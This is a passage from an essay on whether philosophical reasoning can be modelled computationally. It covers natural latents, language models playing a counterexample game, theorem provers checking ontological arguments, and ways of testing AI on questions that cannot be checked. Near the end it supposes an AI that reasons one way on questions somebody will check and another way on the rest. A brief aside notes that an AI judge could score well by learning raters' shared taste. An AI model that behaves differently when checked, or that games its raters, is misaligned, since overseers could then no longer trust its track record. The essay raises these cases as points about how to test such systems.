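Ruthenis also proposes a test that doesn't depend on the formula. After finding concepts that work for one system, we try them on another in the same subject. Phlogiston failed this test, partly because it needed negative weight in metals and partly because chemists adjusted its interactions with air after seeing each result, almost never predicting one. Lakatos would have called this a degenerating programme, and Ruthenis compares it to overfitting, where a statistical model fits chance patterns in its data and then fails on new data.

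In the simpler case of the bag of coins, suppose the first coin lands tails only on the third and tenth of ten flips. "This coin lands tails only on its third and tenth flips" fits the data perfectly but will probably fail on the next coin, while "Each coin has a fixed chance of landing heads" fits less closely but works for every coin in the bag.

The test is useful because a theorist can fail it, and because people can apply it without knowing the right concepts. Chemists could apply it by weighing burnt metal. Someone with a new concept of free will has no comparable measurement and must usually rely on judgments about imagined cases.

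### Recognising a concept and finding one

Once we know about the two kinds of coin, calculating the chance of another head is arithmetic, and Ruthenis would not call it philosophy. But somebody first had to think of sorting the coins into kinds, and a theory of proposing has to explain how they came up with that idea.

People can't rely only on the trial and error that Ruthenis calls "babble and prune", because there are about 52 trillion ways to sort just 20 objects into groups. People do sometimes succeed, so Ruthenis infers that they have shortcuts, but doesn't describe any. The question was still open in a later research programme. *Research Agenda* offers bounties to anyone who finds holes in that programme, and *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* begins by asking which algorithms could carry out the search.

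An explicit procedure gives a partial answer when someone has chosen the Ls and knows all their probabilities. It draws a new value for each observation at random, using only what the other observations imply about it. With many flips of one coin, the new flips reflect the same bias as the old ones but otherwise have little to do with them. Together, the new values are nearly as good a natural latent as any that exists, and nobody has to guess H beforehand. But the procedure only produces more data, and a person still has to extract the idea of a bias from it. It also requires probabilities for everything that might be observed, which early chemists did not have.

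Another theory, by Sam Eisenstat, gives a score for comparing whole systems of concepts. *Condensation* introduces it as similar in aim to Wentworth's work. In this theory, some concepts can apply to all the observations and others to only a few. If points on a map form four clusters, and the clusters form two larger groups, a good system has a variable for the centre of each cluster and another for the centre of each group. A system loses points when a variable contains information irrelevant to some of the observations it covers. If two people's systems both score perfectly, their concepts will be equivalent, provided each concept is taken together with the broader ones above it. A search program could use the score to check whether its system of concepts was improving, but the score doesn't specify what to try next.

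In *The Plan* (2025), a yearly progress report, Wentworth describes the gaps that remain. He considers natural latents a major foothold, but he is now mainly looking for the next one. Natural latents can identify the variables in a law but not the law itself. For a gas, they might identify temperature and volume but not the equation that relates them to pressure. They also don't determine how to represent the information.

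The hardest gap for philosophy is in an earlier step, choosing the Ls. Ruthenis calls this an open question and suggests searching for sets of variables that have an informative H. That could work for trees, which resemble one another in many ways, but in philosophy people often disagree about what belongs in the set.

### Does it work for ethics?

Ruthenis starts from people's moral feelings. Over a lifetime, a brain learns to attach good or bad feelings to thoughts. People notice the feelings but can't directly inspect the rules that produce them, so part of moral philosophy is working out the rules. Someone who feels bad about stealing can imagine a theft that nobody will ever discover. If the bad feeling remains, fear of punishment can't be the whole explanation. A dislike of stealing, killing and making people cry may turn out to come from a more general wish not to hurt anyone. Ruthenis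 would repeat the process across people to find the values of a society.

This is a good description of one thing moral philosophers do, and the imagined theft works much like a controlled experiment. But people also decide which feelings should count. Ruthenis mentions leaving out violent criminals when working out what a society should strive for, and treats this as choosing the data for a method that is otherwise purely descriptive.

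That choice can determine the answer. Suppose nearly everyone in a society despises some minority. We could discover this prejudice by questioning almost anyone in the society, so it would score well on redundancy. It might also explain why people's opinions on many issues are correlated, so it would score well on mediation. The formula can't distinguish a shared prejudice from a shared insight. Similarly, an AI judge could score well on LMCA by learning the raters' common taste.

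A commenter on *The Plan* objected that concepts such as love and humour, and the ways people change their values on reflection, may be natural only for minds built like ours. If so, an AI that understood temperature exactly as we do might still not develop our moral concepts by itself. The commenter had tried to classify human concepts and thought Wentworth was generalising from too few examples.

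### Does it work for knowledge?

Gettier's case is difficult for the formula if the Ls are examples of knowledge and H is what they have in common. Someone must first decide whether Smith's belief about the coins is an example of knowledge, and that was the question in dispute. Given thousands of ordinary examples and a single case like Smith's, a method that looks for common features would probably treat his belief as noise.

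A more promising way to apply it is to take a group of people with justified true beliefs, pick two further truths at random for each person, and ask separately for each truth whether the person would keep the belief on learning it. Smith, for example, would abandon his belief if he learned that Jones will not get the job. Suppose half the group have ordinary grounds and keep their beliefs nine times in ten, while the other half are right by luck and keep theirs one time in ten. These figures are invented to match the two kinds of coin. Someone who would keep the belief on learning the first truth then has an 82 per cent chance of keeping it on learning the second, compared with 50 per cent for the group as a whole.

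So the two results are still dependent when we know only that a person has a justified true belief, but they become independent when we also know whether the person was lucky. The formula could therefore show, without anyone's verdict about Smith, that the old definition combines two different kinds of belief. This would be an advantage over the model of reflective equilibrium, which needs that verdict as an input.

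But somebody still has to think of the test. Some epistemologists had a similar idea around 1970 and defined knowledge as justified true belief that no further truth would undermine. Critics replied that a misleading truth can undermine a belief that plainly is knowledge. The test would also show only that the distinction helps with prediction. Strawson could object that people wanted to understand knowledge and were given a different concept.

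Ruthenis takes lasting disagreement over concepts, as in psychology, as a sign that nobody has found the right ones. The many failed definitions of knowledge could be another example. But Wentworth and Lorell point out that some sets of observations have no natural latent. Two single flips of a coin from the bag have no exact natural latent, because the flips are correlated but there is nothing you could learn for certain from each one separately. Philosophers may likewise still disagree about knowledge because there is no natural concept to find.

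### What the judges thought

David Manley, a philosopher who judged the competition, thought the essay had defined "one characteristic thing philosophers (and often other theorists) do". Physicists also argue about which ontology suits their subject, for example whether it should include strings. In Manley's view, philosophers of physics ask how rival ontologies relate to reality, especially when no possible evidence could decide between them.

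The theorem about Alice and Bob supports this criticism. Most interpretations of quantum mechanics make the same predictions, and Ruthenis uses the debate over them as an example of searching for an ontology. Natural latents can identify concepts that all the interpretations must be able to express. But philosophers argue about the parts where the interpretations differ, and the theorem gives them no reason to prefer one interpretation's account of those parts over another's.

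Manley also worried that the formula fails when a concept can take incompatible forms, since a tree can't have two different numbers of leaves at once. This objection is easier to answer, because if each L is a different tree, one can have more leaves than another without contradiction.

According to AI Impacts, the judges mostly commented on a version that Ruthenis later revised. Bradford Saad, another philosopher, thought the definition captured at best a fairly narrow aspect of philosophy and might work better as an account of how people develop conceptual schemes. Linh Chi Nguyen, who researches how AI systems make decisions, thought the essay made many interesting claims without arguing for them. Both advised readers to be critical.

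The definition doesn't separate philosophy from other fields well, because it includes some physics and leaves out much of what philosophers do. It is more useful as a theory of how people form concepts, which is one part of proposing ideas. Gettier proposed a case but no new concept, so even a complete theory of concept formation would not explain his paper.

### Changes in the philosopher

None of these models explains how the hidden state in Dai's three-part model changes. A philosopher who finds a good concept may then look for others differently, but natural latents describe only the concept.

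In the half of the essay about wisdom, Ruthenis comes closest to explaining where new concepts come from. At one in the morning, someone with an early appointment decides that one more chapter can't hurt, and keeps deciding this until 6:40. A week later the same reasoning seems just as convincing, but they no longer trust it and go to bed. Ruthenis defines a wise rule as one that predicts what will really happen to someone who follows an ordinary way of reasoning. Such rules often survive only as instincts or hunches, which would help explain why nobody can observe the hidden state.

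Some epistemologists seem to have learned in this way. After enough definitions of knowledge had failed, they doubted the next one before anyone had refuted it. But Ruthenis describes what a wise rule does without giving a procedure for learning one, and admits that parts of the account are shaky. The tired reader finds out the next morning that the reasoning was bad, and epistemologists had counterexamples, but a philosopher who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem may never get a comparable correction. Although logical induction has an exact rule for shifting influence between ways of reasoning, it too depends on bets that are eventually settled. Nobody has used either idea to reconstruct how a particular philosopher's judgement changed.

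## Have machines reproduced any piece of philosophical work?

Nobody has used reflective equilibrium, logical induction or natural latents to reproduce a philosopher's work. But programs built without any theory of philosophy have done some philosophical tasks. Language models have criticized and revised definitions, and researchers have used theorem provers, which search for proofs by fixed rules, to examine arguments for the existence of God. To meet the working-part milestone, such a program must reproduce a known piece of philosophy by an explicit procedure, without being given the answer.

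### The Counterexample Game

Philosophy graduate students sometimes play a game in which one player defines a concept, another describes a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first revises the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play it. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple starting definition for each of 20 concepts, including friend, game, lying and knowing. One instance of a model wrote a counterexample, another revised the definition, and the cycle repeated. The instructions ruled out revisions that changed the subject, made the definition trivial or merely listed exceptions.

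Claude Opus 4.5 made every move in some chains, with six chains of ten rounds for each concept, or 1,200 rounds in all. In the other chains, which were fifty rounds long, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random, for a total of 6,000 rounds. In half the chains, the models could see everything that had happened so far, which made almost no difference.

Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students each judged the same 60 counterexamples from early in Opus's chains. They accepted 32 per cent on average, while Opus, acting as a judge, accepted 60 per cent. Of the 300 human judgments, 120 were on counterexamples that Opus rejected, and 108 of those (90 per cent) agreed with Opus. The other 180 were on counterexamples that Opus accepted, and only 84 of those (47 per cent) agreed.

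The humans also disagreed with one another. Any two gave the same verdict on 57 to 78 per cent of the counterexamples, while two people who each accepted 32 per cent at random would agree on 56 per cent. Corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa, agreement ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of humans and was 0.42 between Opus and the human majority. People can recognise a good counterexample to some extent, but a single rater's verdict is weak evidence of whether it is good.

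### From poker to make-believe

One chain began with the definition "A game is an activity done for fun." The first counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. Poker is still a game, so all five humans and Opus accepted the counterexample, and the repairer revised the definition.

The next counterexample was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five humans rejected it because they didn't think such play was a game, and the fifth thought it plausibly was. Opus accepted it, claiming that developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all treat make-believe as a game. The procedure required the repairer to make a revision after every counterexample, good or bad.

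This happened often. Opus judged only 36 per cent of the counterexamples in its own chains valid. If the human raters would have confirmed its verdicts throughout at the same rates as in the sample, they would have accepted about

0.36 × 0.47 + 0.64 × 0.10 ≈ 23 per cent,

so roughly three repairs in four answered an objection that a typical rater would have dismissed.

Over fifty rounds, the definitions in the mixed chains grew from an average of 11 words to 95 and came to look like lists of special cases. Opus's ratings of their accuracy rose for two rounds and then stopped, while its ratings of their conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7 out of 5. The share of counterexamples it judged valid fell from 48 to 9 per cent, probably not because the definitions were getting harder to refute, since their accuracy ratings would then have kept rising. Both ratings come from Opus, though, and nobody checked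 the later definitions by hand.

Some chains of definitions repeatedly dropped and restored the same condition. In Opus's chains for "expert", the requirement that an expert understand principles appeared and disappeared about four times in ten rounds. In the chains for "forgive", nearly every definition included giving up resentment.

Philosophers have struggled to define "game" too. Ludwig Wittgenstein used it as an example of a word whose instances share only overlapping resemblances. Bernard Suits replied in 1978 that playing a game means voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers, for example, could carry the ball to the hole but accept a rule against it. His definition is still disputed, but it covers the unhappy poker player without a special clause because it doesn't mention fun. Suits based his definition on a different idea, which is a much bigger change than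 adding an exception for professionals.

### Are counterexamples enough?

Lakatos studied this question in mathematics before he wrote about research programmes. His main example in *Proofs and Refutations* was Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube satisfies the formula, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside it does not, since 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

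It is better for a mathematician to examine the proof than to add "except for solids with cavities" and wait for the next counterexample. The proof removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat, which can't be done with the hollow cube because its surface is in two separate pieces. Requiring that the surface can be stretched flat once a face is removed also excludes a solid shaped like a picture frame, which a mathematician who only added exceptions would have had to discover and list separately.

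The models had nothing like this proof. Nobody had given them a reason why games should be fun, so they couldn't use the poker player to find which part of the reason was wrong. They also couldn't reject a bad counterexample the way Weatherson was prepared to reject Gettier's. The result is evidence that, at least for these models, conjecture and counterexample are not enough without a reason behind the conjecture and the ability to reject bad counterexamples.

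The strength of the evidence depends on how people would do under the same rules, which Drucker and Mahowald didn't test. Philosophers have improved their accounts of causation over decades, but a few graduate students playing fifty rounds in one afternoon might also end up with a 95-word definition. Newer models may also play better.

The experiment doesn't meet the working-part milestone. The cycle is explicit, but a language model performs all the difficult steps in each round, and nobody can write down how it does so. Even an excellent counterexample to a definition of knowledge would prove little, because the models' training data included the literature on Gettier.

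### Anselm with one premise

Theorem provers are a better test in one respect, because people can state every rule they use. In the eleventh century Anselm of Canterbury argued that God, as the greatest conceivable thing, must exist. Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta formalised his argument in 1991, in a logic that allows for conceivable things that don't exist. They used three premises:

- Of any two different things, one is greater than the other.
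- There is a conceivable thing such that nothing greater is conceivable.
- If the greatest conceivable thing doesn't exist, then something greater than it is conceivable.

Twenty years later they reported in *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011) that a prover called PROVER9 had found a valid argument from a single premise, the third. In their version, the argument runs as follows:

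1. Suppose that the greatest conceivable thing doesn't exist.
2. By the premise, some conceivable thing is greater than it.
3. "This is greater than the F" can be true only if there is such a thing as the F. So there is a greatest conceivable thing.
4. Nothing conceivable is greater than that, which contradicts step 2. The supposition was false, and the greatest conceivable thing exists.

In *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)* (2017), Oppenheimer and Zalta withdrew part of their claim. PROVER9 has no notation for "the F", so they had used substitutes, and in one place the same formula stood for two different claims, which made the proof too easy. When they encoded the argument properly, PROVER9 needed all three premises. The four steps above are still valid, and PROVER9's output led Oppenheimer and Zalta to them, but they now say this argument "is not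 the proof that PROVER9 found". The philosopher Paweł Garbacz had pointed out some of the mistakes in 2012.

The shorter argument also assumes more than it seems to. Suppose there is no greatest conceivable thing. Then it doesn't exist, so the third premise requires something greater than it, and step 3 rules that out. So anyone who accepts the third premise is also committed to the second, and a reader who doubts that there is a greatest conceivable thing has no more reason to accept the shorter argument than the original.

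PROVER9 doesn't meet the milestone here, because its proof depended on a faulty translation and people had to construct the sound version. Faulty translation is a general weakness of computer-checked philosophy, since a checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from some formulas but not that the formulas express what the philosopher meant.

### A contradiction in Gödel's axioms

Gödel wrote his own argument for God's existence, using the logic of possibility and necessity, and left a version dated 1970. It takes the idea of a "positive" property as undefined and calls a being God-like if it has every positive property. Two more definitions matter here:

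- A property is an essence of x if it necessarily implies every property that x has.
- x has necessary existence if, for every essence of x, there must be something that has it.

Benzmüller and Paleo (2016), in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, reported that these definitions contradict Gödel's axioms. A prover called Leo-II had found the contradiction. It uses three of the axioms:

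- Of a property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
- Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
- Necessary existence is positive.

Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, reconstruct the reasoning in a form that people can follow:

1. Consider an empty property, such as being different from oneself. Nothing could have it, so it is trivially true that whatever has it also has any other property you like. It therefore counts as an essence of everything.
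2. A being with necessary existence would need something to have each of its essences, including the empty one. That is impossible, so nothing can have necessary existence.
3. Necessary existence is then an empty property too, and it implies every property for the same reason. Since it is positive, being different from oneself is positive.
4. But being different from oneself also implies being identical to oneself, so that is positive as well. A property and its negation are now both positive, which the first axiom forbids.

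(These steps assume that at least something is possible. If nothing were, every property would trivially be positive, which also breaks the first axiom.)

The repair is one clause saying that x must have any property that is an essence of x. The logician Dana Scott, to whom Gödel had shown his notes, included this clause in the version he presented at Princeton. He thought it natural and didn't know that it prevented a contradiction. Some of Gödel's earlier notes also contain it. The philosopher Robert Adams had noticed that an impossible property would be an essence of everything and that unwelcome conclusions followed, but he didn't call the axioms inconsistent. On a mailing list in 2022, the mathematician Timothy Chow called the problem minor and fixable, which is fair. The contradiction was still a new result about a much-discussed argument, and the researchers who ran Leo-II hadn't expected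 it.

People supplied the axioms and translated them into the prover's language, in which "necessarily P" becomes "P is true in every accessible possible world". Leo-II then found the contradiction using explicit rules, without being given the answer. People also worked out why the contradiction arises. This is the clearest case so far of a program meeting the working-part milestone, and its users didn't already know about the contradiction.

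Leo-II's success meets the milestone for a very narrow part of evaluation. Logicians already understood what it means for axioms to contradict each other, and they knew complete systems of rules for logics of this kind. Given enough time, a prover with such rules will find any contradiction that exists, but it may search forever if there is none. The result therefore confirms that an old theory of deduction works on philosophical arguments, but it adds little to what people understand about the rest of philosophy.

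### A counterexample with two worlds

Other programs look for situations in which a claim is false. A recent example concerns "modal collapse", the conclusion that everything true is necessarily true. It follows from Gödel's argument even after the repair, and many philosophers consider this a serious defect in the argument.

Gödel's positive properties form an ultrafilter, which roughly means that they include exactly one of each property and its negation, along with every property that follows from those included. In 2026 Piergiorgio Odifreddi and Gomes argued that any theory that describes positive properties this way, and takes God to generate them, must imply modal collapse.

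Benzmüller (2026), in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, refutes this with a model that the program Nitpick first found by searching through small structures. The model contains two possible worlds, each accessible from both, and a single individual who is God-like in both. In each world, the positive properties are exactly those that the individual has there, and they form an ultrafilter generated by that individual. A statement that is true only in the second world is true there but not necessary, so there is no modal collapse.

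Benzmüller strengthened the model slightly and proved that it has the required features, so the result doesn't depend on trusting Nitpick. He also identified the assumption that causes the collapse, which is Gödel's separate axiom that positive properties are necessarily positive. The axiom fails in the model, where the property of being such that q is true is positive in the second world but not in the first. Given an ultrafilter, the axiom and modal collapse are equivalent. Lakatos admired this kind of result, in which a counterexample leads to the hidden condition.

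Nitpick meets the milestone for one kind of proposing, by the same standard as Leo-II, because it found a counterexample by explicit search. Unlike Gettier's case, this counterexample doesn't depend on a judgement about what a word covers. But Odifreddi and Gomes could say they meant an ultrafilter that stays the same in every world. Benzmüller accepts that the remaining disagreement is about what to count as part of the ultrafilter structure, and a search through models can't decide that.

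### Working with language models

In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026), Benzmüller used Claude, a language model, to help translate thirty formal theories about Gödel's argument from one proof checker, Isabelle, to another, Lean. A separate program compared 548 statements and found each one identical in both versions, and Lean checked the proofs.

Claude started from formulas people had already written. Benzmüller and Scott had made the harder choices when they translated Gödel's manuscript, such as whether a positive property is a concept or a set of individuals, and whether "everything" includes things that exist only in other possible worlds. The first choice is philosophical because it affects whether modal collapse follows.

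The same work tests theorem provers on 294 theorems from the thirty theories. The provers received the axioms and the statement to prove, but none of the intermediate results. Six provers together proved 232 of the theorems within a minute each. They can therefore reconstruct most of the deductive steps in a well-known philosophical debate if someone supplies the conclusion of each step. The results depended heavily on settings. One prover, Zipperposition, proved 101 theorems in a single mode and 213 with the mixture of modes its developers recommend.

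*Proofs Without Nominals* (Benzmüller 2026) takes up questions that Benzmüller and Scott had left open. One was whether a weaker logic is enough to prove a crucial theorem, that if a God-like being is possible, it exists necessarily. The known proofs assumed that if one world is accessible from another, the reverse is also true. In July 2026 Benzmüller suggested in a talk that AI systems might help, and proofs followed within a day. He wrote the Lean version in continuous interaction with Claude, so it is hard to say which of them contributed which ideas.

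Benzmüller then found the first proofs too easy to be convincing. They relied on the axiom that any combination of positive properties is positive, which Gödel had suggested in a footnote about "any number of summands", and they applied it to a combination of no properties at all. In a world without a God-like being, applying the axiom this way makes the absence of such a being a positive property. A contradiction follows, so every world must contain one. The proofs were correct, but hardly anyone would accept this as a reason to believe in God. Benzmüller restricted the axiom to combinations of at least two different properties and proved the theorem again, though one version of the argument also required changing a definition.

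A proof checker would have accepted the easy proofs. Philosophical judgement was needed to decide that they exploited a loophole and that Gödel's footnote was better read another way. In *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2022), Benzmüller had similarly presented a shorter argument, found by experimenting with a proof assistant, and left philosophers to assess how persuasive it was.

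### When counterexamples did help

The same work contains a more successful attempt to test a conjecture with counterexamples. The computer encoding of Gödel's argument can refer to individual possible worlds, but Gödel's own language cannot. A proof that does so might therefore establish something about the encoding but nothing about Gödel's argument. Benzmüller wrote a program to flag these proofs and conjectured that it would flag all of them.

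Björn Lindheim, a reader, looked for one with a team of agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and found it. Benzmüller corrected the program, but the offending reference could be moved to another place that the program didn't check. He then adopted a stricter check and proved that any proof that passes it holds in every model suited to Gödel's language. The exchange ended there, after very few rounds.

This case differed from the chains about games and experts because Lean rejected every invalid counterexample before anyone spent time on a repair, and the theorem about the stricter check gave a reason why no further repair would be needed. Few philosophical definitions can have a checker like Lean, but more could have an explicit reason why they ought to hold. A repairer could then work on that reason instead of the definition's wording.

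Within days, Lindheim's agents also settled several questions that Benzmüller had left open. For one of them, they adapted an infinite model that Benzmüller had built. Programs like Nitpick search only small finite structures, so they couldn't have found it.

### Doing philosophy and explaining it

The agents can therefore do more than the older programs, but people understand much less about how they do it. Anyone can read the rules that Leo-II follows, explain why they never derive a false conclusion from true premises, and describe the problems Leo-II will fail on. Nobody can do this for the agents, because their proofs show why the results are true but not how the agents found them.

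The agents are, in Dai's terms, a black box. A checked proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether an argument is valid, but a computational theory would also have to explain why the agents succeed or fail.

The Counterexample Game would be an inexpensive place to start. There are several competing explanations of why its definitions got longer without getting better. If the main problem is that the models have to respond to bad counterexamples, having a strict judge discard those should stop most of the growth and raise accuracy. Drucker and Mahowald suspect that models may mistake length for quality, in which case a word limit should help. If the models fail because, unlike Suits, they don't look for a new idea, neither change will make the definitions much more accurate. A team could run the original game and both variants on the same 20 concepts, then have human judges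 rate the definitions without knowing which version produced them.

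## How could a theory be tested on questions whose answers nobody can check?

Lean could reject bad counterexamples to Benzmüller's conjecture, but no program can check whether people should take one box or both in Newcomb's problem. People would most want a theory of philosophical reasoning for questions like the second, so researchers need indirect ways to test one. They could compare the theory with human judgements, compare separately built models with one another, try the theory's methods on questions with checkable answers, or let each generation of AI judge the next.

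### Predicting what people conclude

A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposed checking models of philosophy against "held-out" human reasoning, meaning reasoning not used to build the models. Some suitable data already exist. In November 2009 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed philosophers on 30 questions. Bourget and Chalmers reported the results in *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, focusing on 931 philosophers at 99 leading departments. They repeated the survey in 2020 with 100 questions and a wider group. The table gives the share of philosophers at comparable departments who accepted or leaned towards the most popular answer.

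| Question | Most popular answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world? | Yes, and we can know about it | 82% | 83% |
| Is there a god? | No | 73% | 74% |
| Is free will compatible with determinism? | Yes | 59% | 63% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes | 57% | 57% |
| Are there moral facts? | Yes | 56% | 60% |
| One box or two in Newcomb's problem? | Two | 31% | 31% |
| Which theory of ethics is right? | Deontology, which centres on duties | 26% | 23% |

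A theory could be tested on how well it predicts the 2020 figures from everything written before then. Copying the 2009 figures would give an average error of only about two percentage points, so a theory would have to do better than that to deserve credit. The totals don't show every change of mind, since changes in opposite directions cancel out.

Beating human forecasters would be less impressive for a theory. In 2009, 727 people, including 438 professional philosophers and people with doctorates, also predicted the survey's results. Bourget and Chalmers concluded that philosophers had quite inaccurate beliefs about what their colleagues think.

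A better test would be to predict a philosopher's answer to one question from their answers to others. Some answers are strongly correlated. In 2020, for example, belief in God had a correlation of 0.72 with the view that a designer explains why the laws of physics permit life. But belief in God accounted for only 3.5 per cent of the variation in philosophers' answers to all the other questions, and the ten most informative answers together accounted for 11.9 per cent. If philosophers derive their particular opinions from general principles, a good theory of how they do it should predict their answers much better than these simple statistics do. If it can't, many of their opinions may be less connected than philosophers think.

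In the 2020 survey, 23 per cent of the philosophers who had the question in their compulsory set accepted or leaned towards the view that knowledge is justified true belief. A model that had learned from textbooks that Gettier refuted this definition would probably have guessed a much lower figure. Some of these philosophers may have had in mind a stricter kind of justification, which rules out lucky cases like Smith's. Others may work in other fields and follow epistemology only loosely.

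### Correct predictions of bad judgements

A theory can predict people's judgements accurately because it shares their mistakes. The survey included Thomson's case of the runaway trolley and a variant in which the only way to save the five people is to push a man off a footbridge. Among philosophers who would not push him, 84 per cent would divert the trolley if they answered that question first, but only 67 per cent would if they answered the footbridge question first. Some of them may have noticed a real similarity between the cases, but the order of the questions doesn't affect what anyone ought to do. A descriptive theory should predict this difference, while a normative theory should give the same answer for both groups.

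Researchers might try to avoid such problems by using only experts' judgements. In the philosophy of religion, 78 per cent of specialists who took a side believed in God, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. Perhaps the specialists know the arguments better, or believers are more likely to choose the subject. The survey results fit either explanation, and a model that matched the specialists' views would usually be wrong about the views of other philosophers.

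Dai worried mainly that held-out tests would miss whole classes of problems. For example, causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about, gives the same advice as evidential decision theory about umbrellas, insurance and nearly every other ordinary choice. Before Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, a model of good decisions could have passed every held-out test anyone was likely to set, and nobody would have known which theory it followed.

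A partial remedy is to hold out whole topics as well as individual judgements. Researchers could build a model from debates about knowledge and test it on debates about personal identity. This would expose a model that had only learned how epistemologists write, but researchers still couldn't test a model on topics no one has thought of yet.

The commenter also wanted to compare the models with people reasoning in protected conditions. Dai imagined putting excellent philosophers and AI researchers in a safe and productive environment, with no time pressure, and letting them delegate to other reasoning processes. Dai thought this would be safer than relying on the models. Such a project would also provide much better data than a survey, but nobody has run one, and the participants might need decades.

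### How much is agreement worth?

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), Chalmers argued that philosophers have not converged on the truth about the big questions nearly as much as scientists have. By his count, only 7 of the 30 questions in the 2009 survey had an answer with at least 60 per cent support. Even that count overstates how far philosophers have converged, because it includes the agreement they started with.

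Chalmers compared progress over time in mathematics and philosophy using two famous lists of problems. David Hilbert set mathematicians 23 problems in 1900, and by 2014 they had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* appeared in 1912, and none of its problems has an answer that everyone accepts.

Chalmers traces the difference partly to premises that people can deny without giving up much else. A mathematician who rejects an axiom to avoid a theorem must give up a lot of other mathematics, but a philosopher who dislikes a conclusion can usually find a premise to reject. The argument then leads to a more sophisticated version of the old disagreement. This is a problem for the agreement milestone, since two excellent models might each defend a consistent position forever by denying different premises.

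He considers seven deeper explanations and thinks none is complete. Experiments with AI models could help to choose between some of them, because they lead to different expectations:

- If philosophers are mostly using words differently, models should agree much more once they have to define their terms.
- If human psychology gets in the way, more capable models should agree more, even when their training has little in common.
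- If some questions have no true answer, capable models that developed separately may stay apart on those questions however much they improve.

Agreement would be good evidence only if the models had reached their answers independently. Take a question with two possible answers and five models that are each right 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five are right is 0.6⁵, or 7.8 per cent, and the probability that all five are wrong is 0.4⁵, or 1.0 per cent. So when all five agree, they are right about 88 per cent of the time.

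Now suppose that on half of all questions, chosen at random, the five models simply repeat whatever view is most common in the text they learned from, and that this view is also right 60 per cent of the time. The probability that a unanimous answer is right becomes

(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.078) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.088) ≈ 62 per cent.

Unanimous agreement among the models has become almost useless as evidence that an answer is right, and it can even be evidence against the answer. If five independent models are each right 40 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, they will be right in only 12 per cent of the cases where they all agree.

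Language models are trained on much of the same text, which represents philosophers' opinions unevenly. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which concentrated on English-language philosophy, 1,430 of the 1,785 respondents described themselves as analytic philosophers. Models trained mainly on the writing of such philosophers might all give answers that dismiss phenomenology without identifying anything wrong with it.

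Researchers could measure this effect by including questions with known answers that most texts get wrong. For example, many introductions to epistemology imply that philosophers accepted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief from Plato until Gettier. If several models confidently repeat this story, their agreement on harder questions should count for less. Training models on deliberately different collections of text would address the cause, but it would be more expensive.

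### Choosing methods by their track record

Carl Shulman proposes using questions whose answers can be checked to choose a way of reasoning about questions whose answers can't. As Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan, developers would train several very capable AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to forming beliefs. One AI might give more weight to judgements about particular cases, and another to general principles. They could also differ in how much they value simplicity relative to fit with the data, and in how they apply lessons from experience to questions that experience can't settle.

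The developers would then see which AIs did best at mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and ask those AIs about philosophy. They could combine the answers from several of the best ones, so that a single AI's peculiarities would matter less.

Human evolution gives the plan some support. Natural selection didn't reward people for being right about philosophical questions such as Newcomb's problem, yet people can do some philosophy, apparently as a by-product of a more general ability to reason. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is perhaps a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, but also recognises that the plan could fail. If careful reasoning only makes beliefs consistent, an AI that starts with the wrong moral intuitions will end up with beliefs that are consistent but wrong.

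However, a track record only tests the parts of a method that affect it. Two AIs could reason identically except that one would give up a moral principle after a single convincing counterexample and the other would need ten. They would get the same scores in mathematics and forecasting, so the plan gives no basis for choosing between them. Weatherson disagreed with most epistemologists about the definition of knowledge for a similar reason: they differed on how much weight counterexamples should carry against a theory.

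Suppose one AI uses method A for every question, while another uses method A for questions that somebody will eventually check and method B for the rest. No track record can distinguish the two, which is a version of Goodman's "grue" problem. A plan to test a theory on checkable questions and then trust it on the rest therefore has to show that the two kinds of question are similar enough. Preferring the first AI seems natural, because its method is simpler and the two kinds of question look similar, but it assumes what the plan has to show.

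The plan is more convincing as a way to remove faults that forecasting and moral reasoning share. For example, people often neglect the size of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, which distorts both their forecasts and their moral judgements. An AI selected for accurate forecasts should be less prone to this mistake. But the selection would have little effect on which moral intuitions the AI starts with.

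### Is philosophy an ordinary science?

Shulman's plan would be much safer if Williamson is right that philosophy is one science among others. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* sets out Williamson's case. On this view, analytic philosophy may be closer to theoretical physics than theoretical physics is to experimental physics, and epistemologists study knowledge itself, just as ornithologists study birds and not the word "bird". Williamson usually takes an alleged difference between philosophy and science and argues that it misdescribes one of them or is minor.

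If he is right, an AI that can do scientific research should be able to do philosophy too, and developers could set many copies to work on small problems at once. Dai thinks the methods people use in science and philosophy don't look very similar, so it would be suspicious if the same AI methods worked equally well for both. The post's author finds Dai's position more likely, though without much confidence.

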